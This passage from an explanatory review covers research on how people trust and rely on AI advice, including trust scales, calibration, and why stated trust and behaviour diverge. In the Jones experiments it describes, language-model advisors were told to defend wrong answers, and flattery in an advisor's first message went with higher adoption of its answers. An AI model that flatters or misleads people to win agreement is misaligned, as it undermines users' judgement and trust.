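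Holstein and colleagues also say the bonuses caused under-reliance, because people accepted fewer of the AI's answers on images where it was better than humans. But accuracy on those images rose from 81.4% with no bonus to 84.1% and 87.1% with the two bonuses. The extra work may have wasted time, but it doesn't appear to have made people reject good advice more often.

Rewards had a more limited effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants could answer or decline questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These stakes reduced requests for AI advice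 from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six questions and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. People without the AI were right on 27–28% of questions.

At those stakes, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with access to the AI were right far less often than that, but they declined only 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. Someone used to getting good answers from chatbots could reasonably expect this one to be right more than half the time. The experiment shows that access to AI made people answer more often and less accurately, but whether they were irrational depends on what they had reason to believe about the AI.

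Effort probably isn't the whole explanation either. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and paying them for accuracy didn't eliminate the effect. The cost-benefit rule assumes that people know roughly how likely they are to be wrong. Someone who becomes more confident after bad advice will underestimate the value of checking it, and may skip the check even when it takes little effort and the stakes are high.

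Relying on an AI without checking is reasonable when a person has good evidence that its errors are rare, or when a check would catch too few of them to justify the effort. Occasional checks help supply that evidence, and a person who never checks will not notice if the AI gets worse. A check can therefore be worth making even when its expected benefit in that one case doesn't justify the effort.

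How much reliance is rational also depends on whose gains and losses count. A radiologist with a long list of scans saves time by skipping a check, but if a tumour is missed, the patient bears most of the harm. Holstein and colleagues raise a similar concern about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make independent work burdensome and pay may not reflect its value. Skipping the check can be rational for the radiologist but over-reliance from the patient's point of view, so a researcher who uses a rational benchmark has to specify whose payoff it maximises.

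## What do trust questionnaires measure?

Whether someone relies on an AI sensibly depends partly on what they believe about it, and most researchers use a questionnaire to ask about those beliefs. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use one.

### How researchers build and test a scale

A trust scale is a list of statements, called items, such as "I am confident in the system". People rate how far they agree with each item, usually from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings. Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers test a scale by looking for patterns in the answers.

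Internal consistency is the extent to which people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly

*alpha* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.92, and researchers generally consider anything above 0.8 good.

Factor analysis identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who call a system "reliable" also call it "dependable", but may or may not call it "deceptive", the scale probably measures two things. Such a scale can still have a high alpha. Suppose seven items correlate at 0.7 with each other, another five do the same, and the two groups are uncorrelated. Alpha for all twelve is still 0.85.

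A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on a valid trust scale should fall when people see an AI make obvious mistakes, for example, and should correlate with scores on similar scales.

### The Jian scale

*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, found that researchers used Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale more than any other published trust questionnaire. The scale is older than today's AI, as Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000.

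To write their questionnaire, Jian and colleagues first chose 96 words that seemed related to trust, with help from seven students of linguistics or English. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people rated how similar 30 of the words were, two at a time. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. "The system is deceptive" came from a group that included "deception", "lie", "phony" and "cheat", and "The system is reliable" came from one that included "friendship" and "love".

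| Distrust items | Trust items |
|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | I am confident in the system |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | The system provides security |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | The system has integrity |
| I am wary of the system | The system is dependable |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | The system is reliable |
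| | I can trust the system |
| | I am familiar with the system |

People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust items, so that 7 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 2, and then average all twelve ratings.

Jian and colleagues justified a single score by a correlation of about −0.95 between words' trust ratings and their distrust ratings. This shows that words that suggest trust, such as "honesty", also tend to suggest the absence of distrust. It doesn't show that a person who trusts a particular machine has no distrust of it, because participants in these studies weren't judging one. The researchers called the scale "proposed" and asked others to validate it. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, which rates questionnaires used in research on robots, note that the original article doesn't define trust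 or report any test of reliability or validity.

### One factor or two?

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

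| | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Both sets of items clearly separated good AI from bad, but a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers much better than a model with one factor. The two-factor model met the study's standards on two of three measures of fit, while the one-factor model met none. On the third, a common measure of misfit, both models missed the target of below 0.06, though the two-factor model came closer (0.103 compared with 0.157).

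Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70. Some of that comes from combining people who watched an AI perform well with people who watched one perform badly, since a bad performance lowers trust and raises distrust in almost everyone. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched the same video, so how much someone trusts an AI is a fairly weak guide to how much they distrust it.

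A single score can hide the difference between someone with little trust or distrust and someone with a lot of both. Suppose a newcomer to chatbots rates all twelve items 2, while an experienced user rates the five distrust items 6, six of the trust items 5 and the seventh 4. After the distrust items are reversed, both average 3.67. Yet the newcomer has hardly formed an opinion, while the experienced user may be happy to let the chatbot write poems but check every reference it provides. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them. A combined score can still show that people prefer a good AI to a bad one, because they trust the good one more and distrust it less.

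Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, also found two factors, in 503 questionnaires from six US Army experiments. They first removed questionnaires with the same rating for every item, and others where most of the trust and distrust ratings were identical. This is a reasonable way to catch careless answers, but it would also remove people with equal amounts of trust and distrust, such as the newcomer in the example. Removing them makes trust and distrust look more like opposites, yet two factors still appeared. The item about familiarity fitted poorly with the rest, perhaps because people can be familiar with a system they don't trust.

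Wright and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with a target-recognition system under four conditions. The combined score was significantly lower in one condition than another. When they scored trust and distrust separately, trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50 and distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55, but neither change was statistically significant. Separate scores are more informative, but each uses fewer items and so tends to be noisier, which matters in small experiments.

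The second factor could also be a side effect of wording. Every distrust item is worded negatively and every trust item positively, and some people misread negative statements or are reluctant to agree with them. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this alone could produce two factors. In their data, however, positive emotions correlated 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust, whereas negative emotions were more closely related to distrust. This pattern partly supports a real difference between trust and distrust, but a better test would include positively worded distrust items and negatively worded trust items.

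### Positive bias and item order

The order of the items might matter too, because the original scale presents all five distrust items first. Someone who has just considered whether a system is deceptive may judge its reliability differently. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different orders.

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the original scale was skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so any bias could affect many results. But *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on a weather-hazard tool for aviation, found no such skew among almost 300 people.

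The distribution of ratings alone can't show whether they are biased upward, because high scores may mean that the system was good. The low scores for the bad chatbot and car show that people are willing to use the bottom of the scale. A small upward bias would largely cancel out in a comparison of two systems, but it would still affect a claim that people's trust in one system is "high".

### Altered and shortened scales

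Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of a scale to suit their experiment. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of altered versions of the Jian scale, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Even Scharowski and colleagues altered the scale for their validation, replacing "system" with "AI".

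Keeping a questionnaire's original wording can be worse than changing it. In the pilot for *Humans vs. Robots*, a study in which people watched a human or robotic hand point at things, some participants thought "the system" meant the stage setup, so the researchers replaced it with "the arm". Larger changes are riskier. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used a different scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, and reversed three of its eight items, for instance by changing "very predictable" to "very unpredictable". Reversing items helps to detect people who agree with everything, but the negatively worded items may form a factor of their own.

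Length is another reason to alter a scale. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people rated their trust after each of 40 trials. The Jian scale would have required 480 ratings per person, so the researchers used a single rating each time. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving study, also defends using a single question, but acknowledges that one rating is imprecise and doesn't reveal the reasons behind it.

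In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the full Jian scale on written descriptions of AI systems and then kept only three of its items, about people's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. In two further experiments with 362 people, the short scale separated trustworthy from untrustworthy assistants and predicted people's intention to use them about as well as the full scale did.

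The short scale seems suitable for tracking changes in trust, but it has no distrust items. Its alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.9 between its three items, so they are almost the same question asked three times. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in the full scale but still averaged all twelve items, partly because alpha was high. However, the invented example with an alpha of 0.85 shows that a high alpha is weak evidence that a scale measures only one thing.

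Other researchers have written new scales for conversational AI. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents a six-item scale tested on 1,000 people in the United States. This scale also has two factors, but they are cognitive trust, based on judgements of competence, and affective trust, based on feelings. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) found the same two factors with a longer scale. Factor analysis can only find groups among the items that researchers include, so these results don't contradict the division into trust and distrust.

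### Four questions in one score

Trust scales often combine questions that deserve separate answers:

| What the question is about | Example | What could confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition to trust | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | No single fact |
| Trust in this system | "I can trust the system" | No single fact |
| Expected accuracy | "What percentage of its answers are right?" | The system's actual accuracy |
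| Intention to use | "I would follow the system's recommendation" | What the person does later |

The Hoffman scale includes items about getting right answers, outperforming a novice, working quickly and being pleasant to use. A slow but accurate system could therefore get the same score as a fast but unreliable one. Körber's 19-item scale covers a system's reliability and its developers' good intentions, but also familiarity and general caution about automation. Reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) judge that the scale defines trust clearly but that its items don't fully capture the definition. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, built an "AI Trust Index" from statements that included interest in using AI and belief that AI is more accurate than humans, although someone can hold that belief without wanting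 to use AI.

McGrath and colleagues asked about disposition, trust and intention separately and compared the answers. A general tendency to trust other people mostly had no clear relationship with trust in the AI. A tendency to trust machines was more closely related to trust in the AI, although less consistently when the AI performed badly. Trust in the particular system was by far the best predictor of intention to use it. That is unsurprising, since people answered both sets of questions within minutes of reading the same short description, and nobody used the AI. The study therefore doesn't show whether trust scores also predict behaviour.

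### Checking beliefs against the truth

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how trustworthy a system really is. A trust score alone can't show this, because no fact about a system determines which score would be correct. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the good chatbot made no mistakes on very easy questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and received an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7. That might be too low for a chatbot with a perfect record, or too high for one that had only answered easy questions. Two people who both choose 5 may also mean different things by it, if one expects the AI to be right 95% of the time and the other 70%.

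Trust scores can show whether trust moves in the right direction, but they may miss important differences. In the weather-hazard experiment, the average trust score was 4.57 for a moderately accurate tool and 4.58 for a highly accurate one. People may not have noticed the improvement, or they may have noticed it and still given about the same score.

An estimate of accuracy is easier to interpret:

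*calibration error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy*

If an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and someone estimates 90, they have overestimated its accuracy by ten percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the estimate and the true figure refer to the same kind of cases. A person who has used a chatbot mainly for simple questions may correctly estimate its accuracy on those questions but badly misjudge the accuracy of its legal advice.

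A correct overall estimate can also hide poor judgement of individual answers. In the earlier example, the AI was right on 88 of 90 clear scans and two of ten blurred ones. Suppose one doctor puts the chance that the AI is right at 90% for every scan, and another puts it at 98% for clear scans and 20% for blurred ones. Both correctly expect the AI to be right about 90% of the time overall, but only the second knows to doubt it on blurred scans.

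To measure this difference, researchers can ask for an estimate on each case and calculate the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (estimated chance of being right − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. The first doctor scores 0.090 and the second 0.036. Even the second doctor can't decide whether to follow the AI on a particular scan from their estimates alone, because the decision also depends on how likely the doctor is to be right without the AI.

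Accuracy estimates can't fully replace trust questionnaires, because trust depends on more than accuracy. A flight-booking app could quote every price correctly and still steer customers towards the flights that earn it the most commission. McGrath and colleagues varied the integrity of AI systems, including a booking app, and found that people trusted the less honest versions much less. Users who were asked only how often the app's prices were right couldn't express that distrust.

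## Why do stated trust and actual reliance diverge?

People who report more trust in an automated system rely on it only slightly more than other people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and "dependence", their word for acting on a system's advice or using the system at all. The average correlation across people was quite low. An earlier version of the review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), put the average at 0.15. Patton found 14 relevant articles and lists 25 correlations from ten of them.

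With a correlation of 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both follow a bell curve, a person in the more trusting half of a group has about a 55% chance of also being in the more reliant half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from only six people, and another six-person result in the same article was −0.16.

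Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied a system's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Average trust and average reliance therefore tend to move in the same direction, but a designer who measured only trust would probably overestimate how much an improvement had changed people's behaviour.

### Following an advisor with a bad record

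Jones and colleagues compared ratings with behaviour in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor who had been assigned an answer to defend. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always defended the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's initial answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

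The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the assigned answer, and some in the fourth talked to another participant. The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer in the final round.

| Experiment and advisor | Right answers revealed after each round? | Final question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
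|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | Felt unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | Felt unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | Felt sure | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | Felt sure | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | Felt sure | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | Felt sure | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | Felt sure | 90% | 55% | – |
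| 4, human conversation | Yes | Felt sure | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after every conversation, so those with the unhelpful assistant had seen it fail four times before the final question. In the final conversation, 61% of them still adopted its answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

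These two figures conflict less than they seem to. A rating of 2.5 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of switching, and the unhelpful assistant came last on both measures (the mixed one was rated 3.9 and the helpful one 4.1). Participants felt unsure about the final question, so the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. But 61% is well above that, so the assistant influenced people who considered it a poor guide.

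Ratings and behaviour diverged differently when people got no feedback. The 128 students in the second experiment adopted the assistant's final answer about 90% of the time, whatever its record, but they rated the helpful assistant as wrong less often (3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for each of the others). Because nearly everyone switched, a difference in behaviour had little room to appear. The third experiment, with 420 students, didn't have this problem, because its final question was the one each student had answered most confidently and correctly. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded at least as many people as the helpful one, although people rated it as less persuasive and more deceptive.

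Even without feedback, students' behaviour depended somewhat on the quality of the advice. The early conversations in the second experiment covered questions that students felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful. They resisted many false claims, but this didn't make them warier of the assistant when they reached a question they felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

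Elsewhere, ratings mostly matched behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants rated AI advisors as more reliable than human ones and adopted their answers more often. The helpful AI scored 5.4 for reliability and the mixed AI 4.3, and participants followed the helpful AI much more often. For human advisors, a helpful record had little effect on reliability ratings or on how often participants adopted their answers, even though participants noticed that the helpful ones had made fewer mistakes.

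### The same person at different moments

Even if trusting people don't rely on AI much more than others do, a person might still rely on it more when their own trust is high. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether a trust rating predicts what people do next. Participants answered 30 problems in a judge-advisor design, with an AI that gave a confidence level with its advice. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

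Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, one with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and one with an overconfident AI. A third group of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each group, the researchers pooled all the cases where a participant and the AI disagreed, and calculated how often participants switched to the AI's answer at each level of their last trust rating. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

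When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

Trust can predict reliance within each person but not across people. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each rate their trust twice, and a researcher records how often they switch to the AI's answer after each rating.

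| | Lower trust | Higher trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trust 2, switches 40% | Trust 4, switches 60% | Trust 3, switches 50% |
| Ben | Trust 4, switches 20% | Trust 6, switches 40% | Trust 5, switches 30% |
| Carla | Trust 6, switches 40% | Trust 8, switches 60% | Trust 7, switches 50% |

Ana, Ben and Carla each switch to the AI's answer 20 percentage points more often when their trust is two points higher. But across the three of them, average trust and average switching rate have zero correlation, because Ana trusts the AI least, Carla trusts it most, and they switch equally often. Ben may be more confident in his own answers, and Ana may never give high ratings. Such differences change little from one moment to the next, so they obscure the relationship between trust and switching across people but not within each person.

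A researcher can isolate the within-person relationship by subtracting each person's average trust and average switch fraction from that person's individual figures, then correlating what remains. In the example, this gives a correlation of 1. Correlating the six original pairs mixes the within-person and between-person relationships and gives 0.38.

Srinivasan and Thomason also pooled cases from different people, so their correlations are not purely within-person. Some of the doctors who gave high ratings may have been generally more willing to accept advice.

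Sorting cases by trust level also makes the correlation look much stronger than it is for single decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust level of 0 to 60% at a level of 10. The correlation between trust and the switch fraction across the 11 levels would be close to 1. But a person at level 10 would still keep their own answer 40% of the time, and if every level were equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.19. The gap between 0.15 in one study and 0.95 in another is therefore weak evidence of how much more trust matters within a person than across people.

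The experiment also does not show that trust caused the switching. Participants saw the AI succeed or fail after every problem, and a recent failure could make them both rate it lower and be less willing to switch. The rating would then predict the next decision even if it only reflected the latest outcome.

### Confidence in one's own answer

Someone deciding whether to follow advice has to compare the advisor with themselves, but a trust questionnaire usually asks only about the advisor. Two people who both give an AI 5 out of 7 may behave very differently if one rates their own ability at 3 and the other at 7. Patton describes research on automation going back to the 1990s that therefore uses the difference between the two:

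*expected use of automation rises with (trust − self-confidence)*

In all three of Patton's own experiments, which involved managing a warehouse or detecting hostile ships, this difference was related to how often people chose to use the automation.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are also consistent with this explanation. In the first and third experiments, some students saw an unhelpful assistant fail four times in a row. In the first, these students' average confidence in their initial answer to the final question was 21%, and 61% of them switched to the assistant's answer. In the third, their average confidence was 95%, and only 21% switched. Confidence may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments took place at different times and, in the third, the assistant was always wrong on the final question. But within every experiment, people who felt more confident were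 harder to persuade.

In their experiment with logic questions, He and colleagues also asked participants how many of the first six they had answered correctly, and compared these estimates with the real scores.

| Estimate of own score | Switch fraction | RAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores were much less likely to switch to the AI's answer. Overconfidence may have reduced their reliance, but ignoring the advice could also have led to the overestimates. Participants estimated their scores after receiving advice, and the AI was right on four of the six questions. Someone who ignored it would tend to get a lower final score, which makes an overestimate more likely even if they were no more confident than anyone else.

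Half of the participants then did a short tutorial that corrected their mistakes on four more questions. It made their estimates of their own scores more accurate without changing how much they said they trusted the AI. Among people who had overestimated themselves, RAIR rose from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%. These increases did not reach the study's strict threshold for statistical significance, and part of them may reflect luck, because some people who overestimated their scores on the first six questions were unlucky and would have done better on the next six anyway. The results therefore only hint that people can learn to use advice better without a change in their trust scores.

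The same researchers describe a clearer mismatch in a study by Schaffer and colleagues. People who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an AI assistant than others did but relied on it less.

### Effort and a lack of alternatives

People may also use a system they don't particularly trust because the work is hard without it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US military aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once and could hand over each one to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology and rated their trust in the system itself on the Jian scale.

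Neither score predicted how much the aviators used the automation. They were more likely to hand over tasks that needed continual adjustment, such as tracking a target, and to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. Both findings suggest that people use automation to save effort, but aviators who used it more did not report a lower workload. The experiment was too small to rule out a role for trust. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would usually fail to detect one of 0.15 or even 0.3.

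In Patton's experiments, the effect of effort depended partly on how difficult the work seemed to the person doing it. When people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In a further experiment, people's ratings of their own workload influenced whether they used the automation, much as effort affects whether people check an AI's answer.

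People sometimes rely on AI they distrust because they have no realistic alternative. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students about getting help from AI and from people. One student considered AI terrible at maths but used it anyway, saying, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Participants in a judge-advisor experiment can always keep their initial answer if they distrust the advice, but a student who is stuck may have no answer to keep, so trust has less chance to influence the decision.

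The students also used AI because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance if they asked teaching assistants, even though they trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge more. One student knew that AI made mistakes but liked being able to "check it privately without anyone judging me". Pal and colleagues conclude that students' trust depends on how competent they think a source is, while their reliance depends more on how easy and comfortable the source is to use.

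The study included only eight students from one university, so it can suggest this explanation but not show how common the pattern is. The researchers also asked students about their habits and preferences instead of observing what they did. Low trust is consistent with frequent use, because a student can use an AI often without accepting its answers. For example, a student who asks a chatbot questions every night but checks each reply may rarely rely on a wrong answer.

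### Persuasion and the timing of the question

An argument can also change someone's mind without changing their opinion of whoever made it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of people who had a conversation with the AI adopted its final answer, compared with 17% of those who saw a bare hint. Participants rated the conversational AI as more persuasive and likeable than the hints, but more likely to have made errors. They presumably followed it more often anyway because it gave them reasons.

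Transcripts from all four experiments suggest that flattery may also have increased reliance. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that they would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers accounted for what the person had written first, but they didn't randomly assign flattery, so it may not have been the cause. If it was, asking people about an AI's accuracy or reliability might not capture its effect at all.

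Ratings and behaviour can also differ because researchers measure them at different times. In the first experiment, when the unhelpful assistant disagreed with people, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. A single rating at the end can't match both figures. Participants gave the assistant its 2.5 after the final conversation and after learning whether its fifth answer was right. Someone who had accepted a wrong answer might have rated the assistant more favourably before learning it was wrong.

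Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by asking about trust before each new problem. However, people may try to act consistently with the rating they have just given. To check for this, they compared people who reported their trust throughout with people who never did. The first group switched in 48.6% of disagreements and the second in 49.9%, so asking about trust frequently doesn't seem to have affected reliance much, at least on science questions.

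### How noise shrinks a correlation

Part of the gap between trust and reliance comes from imprecise measurement. Statisticians call a measure reliable if most of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people. Reliability in this sense runs from 0 to 1. Random noise makes a correlation look weaker than it really is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the reliance measure)*

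Suppose trust and reliance have a true correlation of 0.5. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.3. Trust then appears to explain 9% of the variation in reliance when it really explains 25%.

A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for a switch fraction because people often see only a few pieces of advice that contradict their own answer, and whether they switch on any one of them is partly chance. The more disagreements a researcher observes, the better the switch fraction reflects differences in people's true switching rates.

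| Disagreements observed per person | Reliability of the switch fraction | A true correlation of 0.5 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

An experiment that compares a trust score with one final decision can show almost no correlation even if trust matters a good deal, because individual decisions are noisy. Comparing group averages, as Jones and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem because the noise tends to cancel out.

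Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the studies in Patton's review had typical reliabilities of 0.9 for trust and 0.4 for reliance, the average correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.15 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.25, and trust would still explain only about 6% of the variation in reliance. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliability of the reliance measures would have to be as low as 0.1, roughly what a single decision per person provides.

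The formula also corrects only for random noise. If one person never gives a rating above 5 and another uses the whole scale, their scores will be hard to compare, even though both may answer so consistently that the questionnaire appears highly reliable. Lack of variation can also hide a relationship between trust and reliance. When almost everyone follows the advice, as in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, reliance hardly differs between people, so trust has little to predict.

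### What each measure is good for

Trust ratings can reveal things that behaviour does not. The students who received no feedback in that second experiment noticed a difference between the assistants, which showed in their ratings but not in their final decisions. However, people may not know why an advisor is wrong. In the first experiment, participants thought it about equally likely that the unhelpful assistant had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9), although the second explanation was correct.

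Trust may also matter when people have no choice about using a system. Patton argues that an operator who has to use automation they distrust may find the work more stressful and may watch the system so closely that their other tasks suffer. Two operators who rely on a system equally could then have very different experiences, and a trust questionnaire might help identify the one who is struggling.

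How closely people watch a system may be a better sign of trust than how often they use it. Eye tracking can measure this watching continuously without interrupting anyone. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. But this figure comes from just two studies, with 35 and six participants, and needs confirmation.

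Repeated trust ratings help identify when someone is likely to misjudge advice. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with 60 people who answered science questions with help from a language model. For half of them, the model gave reasons for its answer when their last trust rating was below 5, and often gave reasons against it when the rating was above 8. At low trust, this group rejected 44% of the model's right answers, compared with 65% in the group that received no explanations. At high trust, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. In earlier experiments with a simulated AI, showing explanations every time was generally less effective than showing them only at low or high trust, which suggests that the ratings helped identify when people needed explanations.

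Researchers need a record of how people used an AI's advice to claim that those people over-rely on it, but they can't easily infer people's trust from that record. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust, including one based on the AI's accuracy over the last five problems and another that compared its accuracy with the user's. On data from new participants, the estimates correlated with reported trust at between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was good at identifying moments of especially high or low trust. The researchers also knew the right answer to every question, an advantage that most records of ordinary use don't offer.

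## How can reliance be measured in a conversation with a chatbot?

The measures described so far mostly assume that an advisor gives one piece of advice, that the person decides once whether to take it, and that the advice is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions holds in conversations with chatbots. A user may ask ten questions before deciding anything, and each reply depends on what the user has already written. One reply can contain 20 claims, 17 of them true. Many people also ask about careers, friendships or creative work, where nobody has a list of correct answers.

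### Accepting the reasons but not the recommendation

Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who agrees with a chatbot's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation has relied on it. An invented case shows why this is hard to answer. Dana's car needs a £900 repair. She plans to have it repaired and keep it for five more years, but first she asks a chatbot, which recommends selling it now. The chatbot claims that the gearbox in this model often fails within two years, that a new one would cost more than the car is worth, and that used-car prices will fall next year. Dana believes all of this but still has the car repaired. She now plans to replace it next year, when she expects to pay less.

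If a researcher records only "repair" or "sell", Dana's answer is "repair" both before and after the advice, so her switch fraction is zero, as if the chatbot had no influence. Yet she has given up a five-year plan because of what it told her, and if the price forecast is wrong, she will wait a year for a saving she won't get. If selling now would have been a mistake, her answer would count towards RSR as resisting wrong advice.

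Counting accepted claims gives the opposite result, because Dana accepted all three. But this count, like the agreement fraction, can include agreement that isn't reliance. If a mechanic had already warned her about the gearbox, she would have agreed with the chatbot's claim anyway. The researcher could ask what she believes about each claim before the conversation, but asking about next year's prices might give her the idea of waiting. The count also treats every claim as equally important, although Dana may have decided when to buy because of one forecast.

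Experiments can avoid some of these problems by varying a single claim. If half of a large group saw the chatbot's reply with the price forecast and half saw the same reply without it, the difference between the two halves' plans would show the forecast's average influence, but not which people it influenced.

### Extending the older scores

Some researchers keep the judge-advisor design but replace the simple AI verdict with a language model's written argument. Bo and colleagues asked 400 participants to estimate the contents of jars and to answer two five-option logic questions from the American law school admission test. After first answering each logic question, participants read an argument by GPT-4o for a right or wrong option and answered again. Some read the argument alone, while others read it with a reminder to verify the information, with the model's less certain words highlighted,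 or without its final answer, which left them to work out which option it supported.

The table shows what participants did when their initial answer differed from the advice. The values of *d′*, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, are calculated from these averages.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
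| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

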